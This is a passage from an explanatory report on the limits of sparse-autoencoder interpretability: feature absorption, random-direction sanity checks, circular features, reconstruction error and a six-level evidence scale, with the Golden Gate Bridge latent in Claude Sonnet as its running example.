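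Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B, as Shi and colleagues recount. One latent detected words beginning with S quite well (F1 of 0.81) but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the component for the letter S from the "short" latent's direction, which indicates that this latent had absorbed part of the general latent's function. In a wider set of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent and rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. These tests on a trained model all concern spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

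In Sonnet, the latents for the word "bridge" and for named bridges were active at the same token as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, but that latent could still have absorbed part of their content. If so, clamping it would also add some of the general bridge direction, and the output would look much the same as it would without absorption.

Matryoshka autoencoders partly fix the problem. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must larger sets, such as the first few hundred. This discourages general latents from leaving gaps for more specific ones to fill. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on the spelling test but reduced explained variance by two percentage points. However, researchers impose this hierarchy on the dictionary, and the model may not have one like it.

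### Dictionaries with random directions

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how much of the activations it explains and how easy its latents are to describe. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a dictionary scores on these measures when its directions stay close to random. They trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one control, they drew the decoder directions at random and let training change each one only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

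| Test | Normal training | Directions near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with the best single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests, so the constrained dictionary did almost as well as the normal one throughout.

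A cosine of 0.8 still leaves a direction considerable freedom, because it can consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is enough to point quite clearly at a feature. Completely fixed directions are a stricter control, and the gaps were wider with them. With a fixed decoder, the dictionary explained 58 percent of the variance and scored at most 0.62 for changing facts. With a fixed encoder, the figures were 60 percent and 0.63. The dictionary with a fixed decoder still matched a normally trained one at detecting concepts with one latent, scoring 0.70. Its encoder was free to learn which texts each latent should respond to, and with so many latents some will match a concept by chance.

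People also find patterns in random directions. In an older experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, annotators read the sentences that scored highest along each direction in the language model BERT. They found a common theme for 80 percent of the model's own coordinates and 82 percent of random directions, but for only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. A trained model places similar sentences near each other, so almost any direction picks out related sentences.

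*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses a different control, dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights. The latents in these dictionaries can also look interpretable, which suggests that some descriptions reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

A stricter test can distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a model trained on records of chess games, where the position on the board is known exactly. According to Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, while those for an untrained model scored 0.01. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the dictionaries still missed some of the information about the board in the model's activations.

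Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with one latent per direction. When all directions were active equally often, three of the four dictionary designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of the three recovered only 3. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were active much more often than others, the first three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent and the fourth recovered 43 percent, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

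The space in this experiment is more crowded than in the Gemma dictionaries in the table. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while they have 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. The experiment's features were also independent, unlike those of real text. Still, it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. Dictionaries find frequent features first, so the Golden Gate Bridge is again a favorable case.

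These controls weaken the argument that a dictionary must have found the model's features because its latents have clear descriptions. The high ratings from Claude 3 Opus are therefore weaker evidence for the bridge latent. The effect of clamping is harder to dismiss, because it used only one direction, and a random one would be very unlikely to make Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. In the test of changing facts, the researchers trained a mask to choose which latents to exchange between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and enough random directions together can reproduce much of the difference between two cities.

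A dictionary with fixed random directions also did markedly worse than trained ones when Makelov and colleagues limited the number of latents they could edit. They tested this in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on the method.

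### Circles and curves

A dictionary assumes that each feature has one direction and one strength. Days of the week don't fit this well. The circle in which some models arrange them, which Engels and colleagues found, takes two directions, u and v. If the days are evenly spaced, day number k contributes

cos(k × 360°/7) u + sin(k × 360°/7) v

to the stream. Counting two days ahead would be a rotation by 103 degrees, from Saturday to Monday as easily as from Monday to Wednesday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced only the part of the activation that lies in this plane. On questions about days and months, this reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation, as Shi and colleagues report. GPT-2 small has equally clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a tidy shape alone doesn't show that a model can use it.

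The circle refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis only if it is a single feature. Even then, the circle lies in a plane, and each of its two coordinates is the inner product of a fixed direction with the residual stream, so the hypothesis can be extended to let a feature occupy a few directions together. A feature that no small set of directions captures would contradict even this extended version, but the circles are not features of that kind.

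The circle also may not be a unit at all, since the circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' network consisted of twelve separate features. Engels and colleagues conclude from their result that the plane carries enough information for the answer, but they don't claim that the model calculates by rotating it.

Some features form longer curves. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model that has to keep count of characters represents the count along a curve in a few dimensions. A dictionary cuts such a curve into pieces, with one latent for each range of values. Bhalla and colleagues found that most dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B split up calendar years in a similar way, with some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. Reconstructing these curved families took far more latents than the families have dimensions. A latent for the 1920s would have a clear description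 and might steer the model well, though the model itself might work with the whole curve.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent could be one part of a continuous representation of places that the dictionary has split into separate latents. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which linear probes recovered geographical information from a model's activations, and the bridge latent's closest neighbors in Sonnet's dictionary represent Alcatraz and the Presidio. To test this idea, researchers could gradually change the residual stream from representing the bridge to representing Alcatraz. If the model treated the intermediate points as locations in the bay, that would favor a continuous representation over two separate units.

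### What dictionaries leave out

Even Sonnet's dictionaries leave up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and larger ones may not remove the whole gap. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share is roughly

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. By this formula, the share falls from 31 percent with 16,384 latents to 22 percent with a million, and never below 18.6 percent. The floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they measured, and another kind of dictionary might go lower.

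The errors are systematic. A linear regression on the activation alone predicted most of the variation in error size, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones. Possible causes include rare features that have no latent, and features active so often that the sparsity penalty discourages the dictionary from representing them.

How much a dictionary's reconstruction errors matter depends on whether the model uses the part the dictionary misses. Marks and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model to about 100 latents, which accounted for most of the behavior. When they removed the reconstruction errors from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. But variance can be a poor guide to importance. Braun and colleagues found a dictionary that devoted 593 latents to a single high-variance direction,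 although scrambling that direction after the first token hardly affected the output. Shi and colleagues report both results and warn against converting a gap in explained variance into a gap in performance, or the reverse.

The dictionary's reconstruction error limits what ablating the Golden Gate Bridge latent could show. If researchers set the latent to zero and Sonnet still placed the bridge in San Francisco, the information could have come from other latents or from that error.

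### A forecasting model without signs of superposition

Transformers don't automatically develop superposition. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for it in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. A version with one layer and a residual stream of 16 to 128 dimensions did about as well as the published, deeper versions on eight standard data sets.

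Yıldırım trained dictionaries on MLP neuron activations, with between half and four times as many latents as neurons. He reasoned that if many features shared the neurons, larger dictionaries should separate them better and preserve the forecasts more accurately. But when he replaced the activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions, forecast error differed by an average of only 0.214 percent between the smallest and largest dictionaries. Multiplying each of the ten most active latents by five moved the forecasts by about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

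The result is consistent with the toy network, which stops using overlapping directions when features are few or rarely zero. It may also help explain why simple linear models compete with transformers on these data sets. Yıldırım claims only that the model can forecast competitively without any clear sign of superposition, not that it has none.

Even the evidence for that is indirect. A small dictionary can preserve a vector without separating the features in it, as long as enough latents are active at once. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but the forecasts didn't improve. Yıldırım examined only the MLP neurons, and the layer has twice as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, so features could have their own neurons and still overlap in the stream.

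### From presence to causal explanation

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels to distinguish what different tests establish. The table applies their scale to the bridge latent.

| Level | Claim | Golden Gate Bridge latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain information about the feature | Supported |
| 2. Accessibility | A given type of readout recovers the feature to a given accuracy | Partly supported: precise when strongly active, but with little data on missed mentions |
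| 3. Identification | The direction is the one the model itself uses for the feature | Open |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activations | Not tested for the bridge |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway | Supported for behavior, untested for the pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Not shown |

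Evidence for a higher level doesn't necessarily settle the levels below it. Clamping a bundle of "bridge", "landmark" and "San Francisco" could have the same effect as clamping a single "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, so the third level remains open. Clamping doesn't test the fourth level either, because Templeton and colleagues added the reconstruction error back.

Shi and colleagues place the clamping of selected latents in Sonnet at the fifth level, for the interventions tested. The bridge latent passed the same kind of test, though without an ablation to show how much Sonnet normally relies on it. To reach the sixth level, researchers would have to predict a result they hadn't yet observed. They could predict, for example, that blocking the heads that carry "Golden Gate" to "Bridge" turns off the specific latent but leaves the general bridge latent active.
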